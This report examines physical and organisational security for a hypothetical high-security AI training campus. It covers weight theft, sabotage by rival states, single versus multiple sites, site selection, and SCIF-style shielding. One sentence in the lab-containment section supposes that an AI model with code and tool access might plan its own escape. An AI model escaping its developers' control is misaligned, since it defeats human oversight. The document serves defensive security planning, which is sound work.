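After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, funding became unreliable and weapons scientists went months without pay. In 1996 the director of the country's other main weapons laboratory, at Chelyabinsk-70, killed himself after struggling to pay his staff. The US government funded civilian work in the closed cities, partly because it feared that unpaid scientists would sell their knowledge abroad. Sarov is still closed and still depends on its nuclear institute.

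An AI company could run out of money much faster than a superpower did. If it owned its employees' homes, a failed funding round could leave hundreds of people who know valuable secrets without wages or a place to live. Someone would still have to pay the guards. A planner considering a closed town would need to set aside money to close it as well as to build it.

Sarov also provides a rare public example of insiders misusing a protected computer. In February 2018, Russian security officers detained engineers at the institute for trying to mine cryptocurrency on its supercomputer. The machine was supposed to have no internet connection, and the attempt to connect it reportedly alerted the security department. The engineers wanted free computing power rather than weapons secrets. A campus with 500,000 AI accelerators would tempt insiders with far more computing power, so its security staff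 would have to monitor both the jobs running on the machines and the data leaving the building.

### Laboratories built to keep something in

The highest level of biological containment, biosafety level 4, is for microbes such as the Ebola virus that cause severe disease and often have no treatment. These laboratories have the usual locks and guards, but they are designed mainly to keep the microbes from escaping.

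A researcher enters through an airlock whose doors cannot both open at once, and typically wears a sealed suit supplied with air through a hose. The pressure is higher inside the suit than in the room, so if the suit tears, air flows out and carries microbes away from the researcher. The room is kept at a lower pressure than the corridor so that air flows in through any crack in the wall. Fans draw the exhaust air through fine filters, and heat or chemicals treat the waste water. On the way out, the researcher takes a chemical shower still in the suit. Engineers regularly test the filters, seals and alarms.

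The pressure differences, which depend on working fans, limit the harm from a leak that no one has noticed yet. An AI campus could apply the same idea with a data diode, hardware that sends data in only one direction even if the software on either side is faulty.

Microbes have escaped from laboratories with strict containment. In December 2003 a researcher at a level 4 laboratory in Taiwan caught SARS, apparently while cleaning up leaked waste without proper protection. The following year a Russian scientist died of Ebola after a needle accident. In 2007 foot-and-mouth virus escaped from Pirbright, a British site licensed for the most dangerous animal diseases, and infected cattle on nearby farms. Investigators concluded that it had probably leaked from old drains, and that construction vehicles had carried contaminated soil off the site. A public institute and a vaccine company shared the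 drains and had not agreed with the government on who would pay to repair them.

Other accidents began with samples that staff wrongly thought were dead. SARS spread from a Beijing institute in 2004 after researchers used inadequately inactivated virus outside the institute's high-containment laboratory. Nine people fell ill and one died. In 2014 a laboratory at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sent anthrax samples that might have contained live bacteria to less protected rooms, potentially exposing dozens of staff.

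Waste, samples and people have to leave any working laboratory, and in each of these cases the microbe left with one of them rather than by breaking through a wall. Test results, error reports, broken drives and employees also have to leave an AI campus. Approving files to leave is harder than sterilising laboratory waste, because heat reliably kills a virus when applied correctly, but a reviewer has no equally reliable way to remove hidden information from a long text file.

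Many of these escapes became known when people or animals fell ill. Stealing a copy of model weights doesn't make anyone ill, and the original stays in place. Unlike a microbe, an AI model with access to code and tools might also plan its escape. However, a microbe can multiply in any suitable host, while a large model needs expensive computers to run.

Secrecy can also hide an accident from the public. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian president did not acknowledge the military's responsibility until 1992. A similarly secret AI campus could conceal a dangerous incident from outsiders who need to respond.

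### The guarded laboratory in Shenzhen

A more recent case comes from the AI chip industry. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines use very short wavelengths of light to print the finest circuits on silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML sells them, and export controls keep them out of China. Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (December 2025) described a prototype EUV machine in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen, built by former ASML engineers who had reverse-engineered the company's machines.

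Recruits received identity cards in false names, and one recognised former colleagues who were also using aliases. About 100 recent graduates took apart and reassembled components while a camera filmed each desk. Huawei coordinated thousands of engineers at companies and research institutes across the country. Huawei staff on semiconductor teams often slept at work and could not go home during the week. Managers kept teams apart, so few people knew the full extent of the work.

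The Shenzhen laboratory was therefore one guarded site in a large network. It also depended on outside sources for parts. According to Reuters, the builders salvaged some from older ASML machines and bought others second-hand, sometimes through intermediaries that hid the real buyer. They struggled to obtain optical systems as good as those the German company Zeiss makes for ASML.

These controls did not keep the project secret, because people who knew about it talked to Reuters. Their accounts are the main evidence for what happened inside. The sources spoke anonymously, and the Chinese authorities did not respond to Reuters' questions, so the details of life there are less certain than those of life at wartime Los Alamos.

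ASML's experience is just as relevant to an AI developer. The company restricted knowledge of EUV to selected employees, had staff sign confidentiality agreements and sued over stolen trade secrets. Recruiters in China still hired its retirees, with signing bonuses that started at $420,000 to $700,000. According to Reuters' sources, reverse-engineering the machines would have been nearly impossible without these veterans' experience.

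The prototype could generate EUV light by early 2025 but had not made a working chip. It still had not by August 2026, according to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026). The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

News reports from October 2026 cover related efforts but contain little about the laboratory itself. WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026) reported that a Huawei executive had confirmed that China was developing its own EUV technology. A Shanghai startup, Langdao Silex, showed a separate EUV light source with an output of 15 watts. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) put it three to five years from mass production. Experts interviewed for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubted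 that China could build a commercially useful EUV machine within a decade. They also suspected that some announcements were meant to attract funding or persuade other countries to relax export controls.

China has made more progress with older deep ultraviolet machines, but Stanciuc (2026) reported in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* that the leading Chinese model used Zeiss lenses. Secrecy and money have helped China pursue a difficult technology, but have not ended its dependence on foreign suppliers. An AI campus that tried to manufacture its own chips would face the same problem.

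### Where the comparison with AI breaks

American officials like the comparison with the Manhattan Project. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, a critique of nuclear analogies in AI policy, notes that the US energy secretary called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in 2025. She accepts part of the analogy, because nuclear weapons and AI can each give one person a great deal of power. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that may eventually harm millions of people. A fence around the campus would not reduce that power, and might make it harder for outsiders to see how that person uses it.

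The analogy is weaker when it comes to what was stolen. After receiving the American design, Soviet engineers still needed reactors, uranium and years of industrial work to build a bomb. Stolen weights need only chips to run on, and the illustrative campus's file would take 40 seconds to copy over an internal connection of 400 gigabits per second. The information Fuchs handed over was closer to algorithmic insights, so the estimate of 12 to 18 months saved is a better guide to the theft of insights than of weights.

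Wartime Los Alamos had one customer, the American government, while AI companies have millions. Gibbons emphasises that the harm she fears comes from people misusing a model after its release. Customers can also learn about a model's internal structure. According to AI Frontiers, researchers extracted whole sections of an OpenAI model just by sending it queries. The campus could hold back its best model, as a bomb laboratory would, but its owner would lose sales.

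The basic knowledge behind both nuclear weapons and AI was public at first. German scientists discovered nuclear fission in Berlin, and word spread quickly abroad. The Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov later noticed that British and American physicists had stopped publishing, and he warned Stalin in April 1942. A sudden drop in an AI developer's papers could also reveal a secret project. Unlike in the nuclear case, AI researchers outside the campus would keep publishing, so secrecy could protect a developer's lead but could not stop the rest of the field from advancing.

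AI equipment also changes faster. Hanford's first reactor ran for more than 20 years in all, while AI developers replace their accelerators every few years. If the illustrative campus replaced its 500,000 accelerators every five years, about 270 new ones would arrive on an average day, and the same number of old ones would leave. Any new chip could have a hidden flaw, and any old storage device could still hold secrets. Los Alamos also regularly received equipment, but a campus would have to inspect very large numbers of complex parts for as long as it operated.

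Finally, AI development is funded differently from the Manhattan Project. The historian Tooze argues in *Against historic normalization* (2026) that private wealth and financial markets set the AI race apart. Stopping AI investment might crash the stock market, which cancelling the bomb would not have done. Groves could delay work for security reasons without answering to shareholders, but a company running an AI campus would have to justify each delay to investors while its competitors kept selling.

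## Choosing between one site and several

A developer can house its whole project at one site or divide it among several. Each additional site with a copy of the weights gives thieves another place to steal them from, but also makes it less likely that an attack would destroy every copy.

### The case for one site

One large site has less boundary to guard than several small ones. A square site of four square kilometres needs 8 kilometres of fence, while four square sites of one square kilometre each need 16. Each extra site also needs its own gates, delivery bays and visitor desks, and an intruder could get in through any one that is badly run.

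Guards are hard to share between sites. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues follows the American rules for SCIFs, which require a response to alarms within 15 minutes if secret material is locked away and within 5 minutes if it is left out. A team hundreds of kilometres away can't arrive in time, so every site needs its own guards. Keeping one post staffed day and night takes about five people, allowing for leave and illness. If each site has ten posts, one campus needs about 50 guards and four sites need about 200.

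Separate sites also need long cables between them, whereas staff on a single campus can inspect the whole length of every cable. Four sites that each connect directly to the other three need six links. Thiergart and colleagues require every link to have at least two encryption devices from different manufacturers in series, so that a flaw in one product does not expose the traffic. This may not be enough, since *America's Superintelligence Project* reports that former cyber operators consider even dark fibre (optical cable set aside for one user) highly vulnerable to state attacks when it runs between distant data centres. The details are secret, so outsiders cannot check the claim.

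Finally, people on one site can talk face to face, which leaves no message on a network to intercept. This would matter more in a secure project than in an ordinary company, because Thiergart and colleagues would ban cameras, microphones and video conferencing from Red Zones. Researchers in Red Zones in two different cities could exchange text and code, but one of them would have to travel for them to talk about protected work.

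### Proposals for a national project

The best-known call to move AI researchers somewhere safer came from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, in *Situational Awareness*, a series of online essays published in June 2024. In *lock down the labs*, he complained that anyone could pick up AI companies' secrets at San Francisco parties or through office windows. He wanted all research staff to work in a SCIF, and data centres to be air-gapped and guarded as closely as the most secure military bases. In *IV. The Project*, he predicted that a government project would be under way by some point between late 2026 and 2028, and that a few hundred core researchers would move to "a secure location".

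In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), which quotes the commission, examines a single project under direct government control and warns that a careless or insecure one might harm national security more than leaving development as it is. *America's Superintelligence Project* draws on interviews with more than 100 specialists and recommends building new data centres on undeveloped land far from cities, because in a city a spy with a laser microphone can hide among the neighbours.

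These are mainly arguments for isolation and government protection, which several sites could have as easily as one. Aschenbrenner wrote of data centres in the plural, and thought that those running finished models would need the same protection as those training new ones. *America's Superintelligence Project* also recommends greenfield "sites". The number of projects doesn't determine the number of sites, since a single national project could occupy a dozen locations and two rival companies could rent buildings on the same campus.

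Research on how many projects there should be still helps in deciding how many sites to use. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), the research organisation Forethought points out that some openings for attackers increase with the number of security systems, while others increase with the number of people and buildings. Merging projects reduces only the first kind. By the same reasoning, moving the illustrative project from four sites to one would remove three sets of gates, but a foreign intelligence service could still try to recruit any of its 1,500 staff, and about 270 new accelerators would still arrive every day.

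Some proposals would leave researchers where they are. In *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (Washington Examiner, 2025), the economist Sebastien Laye suggests a partnership like the one that sped up Covid-19 vaccines. Private companies would do the research, while the government coordinated the work and protected it from spies. Laye draws on a workshop with six professional forecasters and five AI policy experts. They doubted that the government could manage AI development centrally, partly because the talent is specialised and dispersed. Most leading researchers work for a few companies based in Silicon Valley, with further teams in London and Paris. A single campus would require many of them to move, some to another country.

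If several governments ran a project jointly, a single site would be harder to agree on, because the host country could seize it. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explores such a project, and one of its notes, *An international project to develop AGI*, includes a draft treaty in plain English. Forethought describes this work as unfinished and does not plan to continue it.

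Aschenbrenner also gives an example that weakens the case for a campus. Quantitative trading firms, which use mathematical models to trade, have secrets that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation, yet the firms mostly keep them. He thinks only dozens of people at an AI company need to know the details of a given breakthrough. If so, a company could put those people in one building and leave everyone else where they are. But trading firms mostly defend against competitors, so their success is weak evidence that the same methods would stop a foreign intelligence service.

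### What a network of sites allows

Thiergart and colleagues do not require a single campus. In their closed network, only a weight enclave has to stay within one facility. A company may have enclaves at different facilities but may not connect them directly by network. Any transfer that exceeds an enclave's limit on outgoing data has to travel on encrypted drives.

A developer could therefore train a model in one state and run it in another, sending the finished weights by courier, much as OpenAI delivered o3 to Los Alamos. Training one model in two places at once would be much harder. During training, the accelerators pool their proposed adjustments to the weights, usually many times an hour. For the illustrative model, one full set of adjustments would take up about 2 terabytes, as much as the weights. Thiergart and colleagues mention a speculative method in which the sites would exchange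 drives once a day, but they accept that their rules may make training across sites infeasible.

Researchers could still work from a remote office in another city, but the office would depend on its encryption devices. If a device shuts the link when it fails, as it should in a secure design, one fault could stop work in the whole office. Thiergart and colleagues have not yet settled how to provide backups for these devices.

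### Theft and destruction in numbers

Suppose a project keeps a full copy of its weights at each of four sites, so a theft at any one of them would expose the weights. Each site has a 5% chance of theft over the life of the project, independent of the others. The chance of no theft at any site is 0.95⁴, or about 81.5%. The chance of at least one theft is therefore about 18.5%, compared with 5% for a single site.

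Suppose instead that each site has a 5% chance of being destroyed. The project loses the model only if all four copies are destroyed, and the chance of that is 0.05⁴, or one in 160,000, compared with one in 20 for a single site.

Nobody has measured these probabilities, and 5% may be optimistic. Aschenbrenner quotes an unnamed security expert who thought that if China made stealing AGI weights its top priority, only something close to a government project could bring its chance of success down to single digits. The comparison between one site and four also depends on assumptions that a planner can vary.

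| Assumption | Theft, one site | Theft, four sites | All copies lost, one site | All copies lost, four sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sites, 5% risk at each | 5% | 18.5% | 5% | 0.0006% |
| Most theft risk and some destruction risk shared | 5% | 7.9% | 5% | 1.0% |
| Better defences halve both risks at the single site | 2.5% | 18.5% | 2.5% | 0.0006% |
| A richer target doubles both risks at the single site | 10% | 18.5% | 10% | 0.0006% |

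Real sites would not be independent, because they would probably use the same accelerators and software and share some suppliers. A flaw that opened one site could therefore open all of them. The second row assumes a 4% chance of such a flaw, plus enough separate risk at each site to bring its total to 5%. The weights are then only a little more likely to be stolen with four sites than with one. But the row also assumes a 1% chance of an event that destroys every site, such as a war, which makes it about 1,600 times more likely than in the first row that all the copies are destroyed. A planner can look for shared weaknesses by listing every supplier that two sites have in common, and by switching off one site for a day to see whether the others can carry on.

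A single site could also have better defences, because the project would not have to divide its best guards and engineers among four sites. However, a better fence would not protect against a component that someone tampered with at the factory.

The last row covers the opposite possibility, that one site attracts more determined attackers. Forethought makes this point about a single national project, which might provoke earlier and more serious attacks, leaving less time to build defences. However, if four sites each hold the same weight file, a thief gains as much from robbing one of them as from robbing a single campus. A saboteur does gain more from attacking a single campus, because one attack there could stop all the work.

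If the only aim is to avoid losing the model, an offline copy in a distant vault is much cheaper than three more data centres, since the 2-terabyte file fits on a drive. Suppose the vault has a 5% chance of destruction but only a 1% chance of theft, because nobody uses the copy. With one campus and one vault, the chance of losing both copies is 0.25%, and the chance of a theft rises from 5% to about 6%. But the vault would not replace the campus's 500,000 accelerators, and a project in a race might not have time to buy more.

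### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

Iran's drone strikes on March 1, 2026 showed that an attack can defeat a plan to spread computing across several sites. *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that the attack hit two facilities of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. Chan (2026) reported in *Iran's revenge* that a drone had landed near the Bahrain building. The strikes damaged structures and cut power, and in some places water used to fight fires caused further damage.

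AWS divides each of its regions into at least three zones, which are physically separate groups of data centres, each with its own power and cooling. A region should keep running if it loses one zone, but the strikes disabled two of the three in the UAE. They also disabled one in Bahrain. Banks, payment companies and the ride-hailing and delivery service Careem reported disruption.

The zones in an AWS region are all within 100 kilometres of each other, which keeps the connections between them fast. That distance protects against a fire or a local power cut, but the same enemy can reach every zone on the same day, so in the terms of the calculation the sites shared a cause of destruction. Greater distance did help, because the disruption stayed local and AWS could advise customers to move their work to other parts of the world. A bank can usually find space in another ordinary data centre,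 but a secure AI project that lost its campus could move only to a site with the same protections, if it had one.

Full recovery took more than two days. Amazon warned customers that recovery would be prolonged because of the physical damage, and late on March 3 it reported only that work in the UAE was progressing. Neither Tom's Hardware nor Chan gives an end date for the repairs.

The Amazon data centres that Iran attacked in the UAE and Bahrain had guards, fences and cameras, which are meant for intruders on the ground. In *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026), an analyst points out that an attacker can take a data centre offline by hitting some of its cooling units, without touching the computer halls. A former White House technology official suggests that data centres in the Middle East may need missile defence. Developers plan to build an AI campus in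 the UAE that would be the largest outside the United States.

These were probably the first deliberate air strikes on data centres. Iran said it chose the Bahrain facility for supporting the American military, and Amazon declined to comment on that claim. The United States and Israel were already bombing Iran, which is much closer to Bahrain than to any site in the American interior. The strikes show that a state will attack commercial data centres during a war, but they are weak evidence about what a state would do in peacetime to stop a rival's AI research.

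### Sabotage by a rival state

Some analysts expect peacetime attacks on data centres. They reason that the first country with superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every task, might gain a permanent advantage. A country that expects to lose the race therefore has a motive to stop the leader, and damaging a data centre is much cheaper than building one. In 2025 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and two co-authors proposed a form of deterrence based on this threat, which they called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Each power would hold back from a bid for dominance because it expected its rivals to sabotage the attempt.

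*America's Superintelligence Project* describes how Chinese intelligence services might watch an American developer approach superintelligence, copy what they needed, and then disrupt the developer's work in ways that looked accidental. Chinese companies would then use the copied work to complete superintelligence themselves. Some of the specialists interviewed, including former National Security Agency officers, thought that theft followed by sabotage was the most likely outcome if nothing changed.

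One former special forces operator estimated that such an attack could destroy a key component of a large data centre for less than $20,000. The security lead of a site worth about $2 billion guessed that getting it running again would take six months to a year. Protecting the site against this particular attack would cost a few hundred thousand dollars. The published version of *America's Superintelligence Project* leaves out the attack method, so readers must rely on the interviewees for these figures.

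Sabotage can also make theft easier. If a rival destroys the only secure data centre, the project has to stop or carry on somewhere less secure, where the rival has a better chance of stealing the weights. For a project in a race, this is the best security argument for a second site built to the same standard. On the assumptions used earlier, keeping the weights at both sites would raise the chance of theft from 5% to about 9.8%. The project could avoid most of that increase by running less sensitive models at the second site and bringing the protected weights from the vault only after an attack.

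Sabotage may not be likely, because a state that attacks a data centre risks retaliation. *America's Superintelligence Project* recommends defences strong enough that any successful attack would reveal who was behind it. This should work better against drones than against a transformer sabotaged in a foreign factory, because the transformer's failure could look like an ordinary breakdown.

The attacker also needs good information about the project to decide when to strike. If it strikes too early, it risks a war over research that might have failed anyway, and if it waits too long, the developer may already have what it wanted. A campus with 1 gigawatt of computing could not hide its location, but it could hide its progress, which would make the timing harder to judge. That secrecy could also lead a frightened rival to assume the worst and strike sooner.

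A third reply is that the attack might achieve little. If the developer has a vault and a second site, one strike would delay the project by months instead of ending it, so a rival has less reason to take the risk. But dispersal doesn't protect against pressure applied away from the sites. Forethought suggests that China might respond to a centralised American project by blockading Taiwan, which would cut off new chips to every site.

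Governments could also try to make each other less afraid. Rivals that belonged to a joint project would have less reason to sabotage it, but a project limited to American allies would not reassure China. None of the national security professionals interviewed for *America's Superintelligence Project* took cooperation with China or Russia seriously, and tamper-proof chips that would let each side check the other's compliance are still years away. *America's Superintelligence Project* recommends that any American project take part from the start in operations to disrupt Chinese AI work. It accepts that this could cause escalation, and argues that even a private American project would probably provoke retaliation. But linking a campus to such attacks would give China more reason to strike it.

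### What to put together and what to keep apart

Training is the strongest case for using a single site, because its accelerators exchange too much data to send by courier or over heavily restricted links. All the accelerators training one model should be in the same enclave. The engineers who repair them also have to work there to replace broken parts.

The researchers who know the most valuable insights, of whom there may be only a few dozen for each breakthrough, benefit from talking freely in a protected room. Their building could be next to the data centre or in a distant city, as long as those who need to talk to each other are in the same place. A city would help with recruitment, but it would give eavesdroppers more places to hide and add a long link to the data centre that needs protection.

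Other researchers can work from several offices on the closed network, because they mostly exchange code and test results. A developer can also run the finished model at other sites, but each one needs its own enclave and its own copy of the weights. Adding sites to provide fast service in more regions therefore increases the developer's exposure to theft. The developer could limit this by serving customers a less capable model from ordinary data centres and keeping its best model on the campus.

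Lawyers, accountants and sales staff don't need access to protected information, so they can stay in ordinary offices. Moving them to the campus would give guards more people to check without making the weights safer. Chip factories can also be on separate sites, as the bomb project's production plants were, because finished chips can travel by truck. The vault should be far enough from the campus that one attack is unlikely to reach both.

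## Choosing the land and designing the buildings

The illustrative campus would use 1 gigawatt of electricity day and night, and that requirement alone rules out most places. The site also needs a way to get rid of heat, enough land to keep strangers away from the buildings, and neighbours who will tolerate the campus.

### Power, water and distance

Almost all the electricity a data centre uses turns into heat. Removing 1 gigawatt of heat by evaporating water would take about 400 litres a second, a quarter of the flow Hanford's planners asked for. Dry coolers, which work like car radiators, use hardly any water but need more land and electricity. Even a campus with dry coolers may depend on a river for its electricity. *Savannah River draws water-thirsty AI data centers on GA-SC border* (Van Brimmer, 2026) describes plans for six very large AI data centres whose electricity will come from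 power plants that draw on the Savannah River. The data centres would therefore shut down if a drought stopped those plants.

A power plant on the campus avoids long transmission lines, which a saboteur could cut far from any guard. If it burns gas, though, it needs a pipeline with the same weakness. Its staff and deliveries also have to come through the gate, so a planner might put the plant between the outer and inner fences.

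Distance from public roads makes spying harder. A radio signal in open air weakens with the square of the distance, so an eavesdropper who has to park 1 kilometre away receives one ten-thousandth of the power available at 10 metres. Open ground also gives guards a chance to spot an intruder before he reaches a wall, though it does little against drones.

Surrounding the buildings with open ground takes a lot of land. If the buildings fill a square 500 metres across and the planner wants 1 kilometre of open ground on every side, the site covers 6.25 square kilometres, or about 1,540 acres.

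### Federal land on offer

The US government owns land of this size at its nuclear sites, some of which already have power lines and water supplies. In April 2025 the Energy Department listed 16 possible locations for data centres, and it later chose four, according to World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026).

The Department of Energy chose the contractor Amentum in July 2026 to negotiate the lease for the 1-gigawatt data centre at the Savannah River Site. The plan includes 2 gigawatts of on-site generation, using natural gas at first and nuclear power later. The investment company Brookfield is to build and run a 1.8-gigawatt campus at Paducah, a former uranium plant in Kentucky. The department expects construction there to finish in 2031 (*Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access*, 2026). At the time of that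 announcement in July, the power contract still needed the state regulator's approval.

Idaho National Laboratory offers developers little besides land. They must arrange their own electricity and fibre and buy water rights on the open market, according to Hogan Lovells' *DOE opens the door to AI data centers and energy projects*. Another law firm, Holland & Knight (2025), reported that applications were due on November 7, 2025, and that a decision was expected on December 19.

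The department has turned down the proposals it received for Oak Ridge, at least for now, to concentrate on Paducah and on Portsmouth, an Ohio site that was not among the original four. Pounds reports in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge* that a spokesman gave no other reason. The two surrounding counties were introducing two-year bans on data centres, though these do not apply within the city of Oak Ridge.

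These are plans for commercial data centres, and the Paducah announcement lists no security requirements. A lease on federal land doesn't by itself bring federal guards or government rules about who may enter. The parcels also differ greatly in how far a building could be from the boundary. The larger Oak Ridge parcel covers 150 acres, so if it were square, no point on it would be more than about 390 metres from the edge. The smaller one is beside a state highway. Savannah River covers 803 square kilometres, so it has far more room for a buffer.

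### Special compute zones

In rebuilding.tech's *Establishing Special Compute Zones*, Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, proposes that the federal government choose regions where companies could quickly build AI clusters of at least 5 gigawatts. Developers who build there would have to invest in defences against state attackers. In return, the government would shorten environmental reviews, lend money for new power plants, and move the developers' orders for turbines and transformers to the front of suppliers' queues.

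Fist argues that a company that spends heavily on security falls behind rivals that don't, and that faster permits would compensate by saving it time. The government would also test the defences with its own team of hackers, help screen staff, and protect shipments to the site.

The bargain depends on the government being able to specify the security it wants. Fist's plan includes writing better security specifications, so companies in the first zones might receive permits before anyone had defined their duties. Once a data centre is running, the government has much less leverage over its owner. It could keep some leverage by releasing loans in stages, after inspectors have checked each part of the building. The 5-gigawatt minimum would also exclude the illustrative 1-gigawatt campus.

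Fist favours federal land partly because local governments have limited control over it. That makes building faster, but residents who have no say in a project may fight it in other ways.

### The dispute in Michigan

The University of Michigan and Los Alamos National Laboratory want to build a $1.25 billion computing centre in Ypsilanti Township. It would start at 50 megawatts and grow to at most 100, a tenth of the illustrative campus's power. The university first considered its own campus in Ann Arbor, but it lacked the necessary infrastructure. Township leaders preferred Willow Run, an old industrial complex, but the university rejected it because of contaminated ground, complicated ownership and a lack of local government support. In August 2026 the university chose 124 acres on Textile Road, which the township had already approved for an Amazon distribution centre.

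*University Approves Nuclear Weapons Data Center, Township Vows to Fight On* (Gault, 2026) reports that the university's regents approved the project by 7 votes to 1 on November 19, 2026. At the meeting, a representative of the electricians' union welcomed more than 300 jobs for its members. A student objected that Los Alamos would use 90% of the centre, and a library worker accused the university of ignoring the residents' refusal. A few hours after the vote, the township's leaders and residents met to discuss how to stop the project. The university plans to start construction in late 2027 and open the centre in 2030.

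Secrecy makes it harder to win over neighbours. On one web page, the university tells residents that facilities handling sensitive information belong at specialised federal sites, not in university research environments, but also lists classified research among the uses of the centre's federal building. A resident who notices both statements has a reason to doubt the university's other claims, and a secure AI campus could not settle such doubts by letting people look inside.

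Openness also creates security risks. To reassure residents about air pollution, the university has published that its backup generators will carry only 10% of the centre's load, which could also help a saboteur choose a target. The campus's owner could show such details to a few local representatives under a confidentiality agreement, but then everyone else would have to trust those representatives.

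### From the fence to the rack

Thiergart and colleagues base the design of the buildings on ICD 705, with layers outside the Red Zone that should detect an intruder before he reaches it. The outermost layer is a fence with sensors and cameras. Testers check it by walking, crawling and climbing across it at different times of day. A sensor is a problem if it goes off every night or if it never reacts to a deer.

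Black Zones can contain the canteen, visitor rooms and loading bays. They are a useful buffer around the Red Zone, because outsiders can't reach its wall without first entering a controlled building. But they also bring cleaners and delivery drivers close to that wall, so the wall has to block sound as well as people.

The walls, floor and ceiling of a Red Zone form one continuous barrier. In many ordinary offices the walls stop at a suspended ceiling, so someone could climb over them or listen through the gap. Thiergart and colleagues ban windows unless a safety code requires them, and those windows must stay shut and block light and radio signals. These rules stop people outside from photographing screens or using a laser to pick up speech from vibrations in the glass. The draft calls for one of two grades of sound insulation. At the lower grade, someone outside can faintly hear loud speech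 but can't understand it. Inspectors play noise inside and measure what comes through, often finding leaks at doors and ducts.

Inspectors also have to monitor construction. In the 1980s the United States found that Soviet workers had hidden listening devices in the structure of its new embassy in Moscow, some of them cast into concrete parts made off-site. American workers eventually replaced the top floors. Because finished walls can hide such devices, a campus needs guards and records for its building materials from the first day of construction.

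Staff enter a Red Zone through a chamber with two doors that can't both open at once. Sensors check that only one person is inside, and the second door opens only after that person proves their identity in at least two ways. This would have made it much harder for Linwei Ding's colleague to scan him in while Ding was in China. If each person needs 15 seconds, one chamber admits 240 people an hour, and 1,500 staff arriving within the same hour need seven chambers. With fewer chambers, people will queue, and someone will be tempted to hold a door open. Fire exits have to let people out quickly, so guards need a plan for checking who comes back in after an alarm.

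TEMPEST measures deal with signals that pass through solid walls. In 1985 the Dutch engineer Wim van Eck showed that a modified television outside a building could reproduce the picture on a computer screen inside. An eavesdropper targeting an AI data centre would more likely look for encryption keys than for the weights, because a typical key is only 32 bytes long and can unlock a stolen drive that holds all 2 terabytes of weights. The draft requires metal shielding around the Red Zone, bans wireless devices and calls for equipment that smooths the power supply.

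The last layer is the rack, the metal cabinet that holds the accelerators. For systems that process protected weights, Thiergart and colleagues specify racks that meet NSA 94-106, a US government standard that requires 100 decibels of attenuation across most radio frequencies up to 10 gigahertz. Every 10 decibels cuts a signal's power to a tenth, so 100 decibels leaves one ten-billionth. By comparison, moving the eavesdropper from 10 metres to 1 kilometre away weakens the signal by 40 decibels. Engineers test a rack by putting a transmitter on one side of the metal and a receiver on the other. The springy metal strips around its door wear out with use, so a rack that passes when new may fail a year later.

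The draft leaves open whether racks need the full 100 decibels of shielding, and whether to isolate the enclave by rack, room or building. If each rack of 72 accelerators were shielded separately, the illustrative campus would have about 7,000 shielded doors to maintain. Shielding whole halls would require far fewer doors, but a technician could then hide a receiver inside the hall, where no shielding would weaken the signals.

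### Getting heat out and power in

A sealed room is much less practical for 500,000 chips than for a few people at desks, because the chips produce so much heat. Removing it all with air warmed by 15 degrees would mean moving about 55,000 cubic metres of air through the walls every second. Water holds far more heat for its volume, so 24 cubic metres a second, warmed by 10 degrees, would be enough. At a flow speed of 2 metres a second, that would still take about 15 metre-wide pipes in each direction.

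A person could crawl through a drained pipe of that size. The US specifications for SCIFs call for bars across most openings larger than 96 square inches, roughly the size of a sheet of office paper, and each of these pipes has more than twelve times that area. Metal pipes can also carry electrical signals out of the room, as a wire would, unless builders connect the pipes to the shield where they pass through it.

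A heat exchanger at the wall solves part of this. Water inside the Red Zone circulates in a closed loop and passes its heat through thin metal plates to a second loop outside. The gaps between the plates are too narrow for a person to get through, and technicians can maintain the outdoor pumps without entering the Red Zone.

Staff inside a shielded room still need fresh air. Engineers can ventilate the room through a honeycomb of narrow metal tubes in the shield, because radio waves fade quickly in a tube much narrower than their wavelength. A tube 1 centimetre wide and 4 centimetres long weakens signals up to 10 gigahertz by about 100 decibels. If someone later pushes a cable through a tube, the cable carries signals past the shield. An inspector can find such a cable with a torch if the installers left enough space to look.

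Power cables need filters that let the supply through but block the faster fluctuations that could reveal what a chip is calculating. These filters do not hide slow changes. When thousands of accelerators pause together, the building draws less power, and anyone who can read the meter at the substation may be able to tell when a training run starts and stops. Large enough batteries can smooth out these changes.

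Several Red Zones may also share a cooling plant, a power supply or a fire suppression system. Thiergart and colleagues have not yet decided how to isolate these shared systems from each other. Until they do, a builder who gives each Red Zone its own equipment will spend more but prevent a single fault or saboteur from reaching several rooms.

### What commercial standards leave out

Commercial data centres already have fences, guards, badges and cameras, but their best-known rating mainly measures reliability. The Uptime Institute, an industry body, grades data centres from Tier I to Tier IV by how well they keep running when equipment fails. A Tier IV building has separate power and cooling routes, so one broken part doesn't stop the computers. But each extra route needs another hole in the Red Zone wall that builders must seal and inspectors must check, so the most reliable design is harder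 to secure against spies.

Other standards, such as ISO 27001 and SOC 2, deal with security more directly. Their auditors examine how a company manages risks and whether it follows its own controls. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), widely used standards rarely recommend enough protection against stray signals outside classified settings, and they give too little coverage to the integrity of weights saved partway through training.

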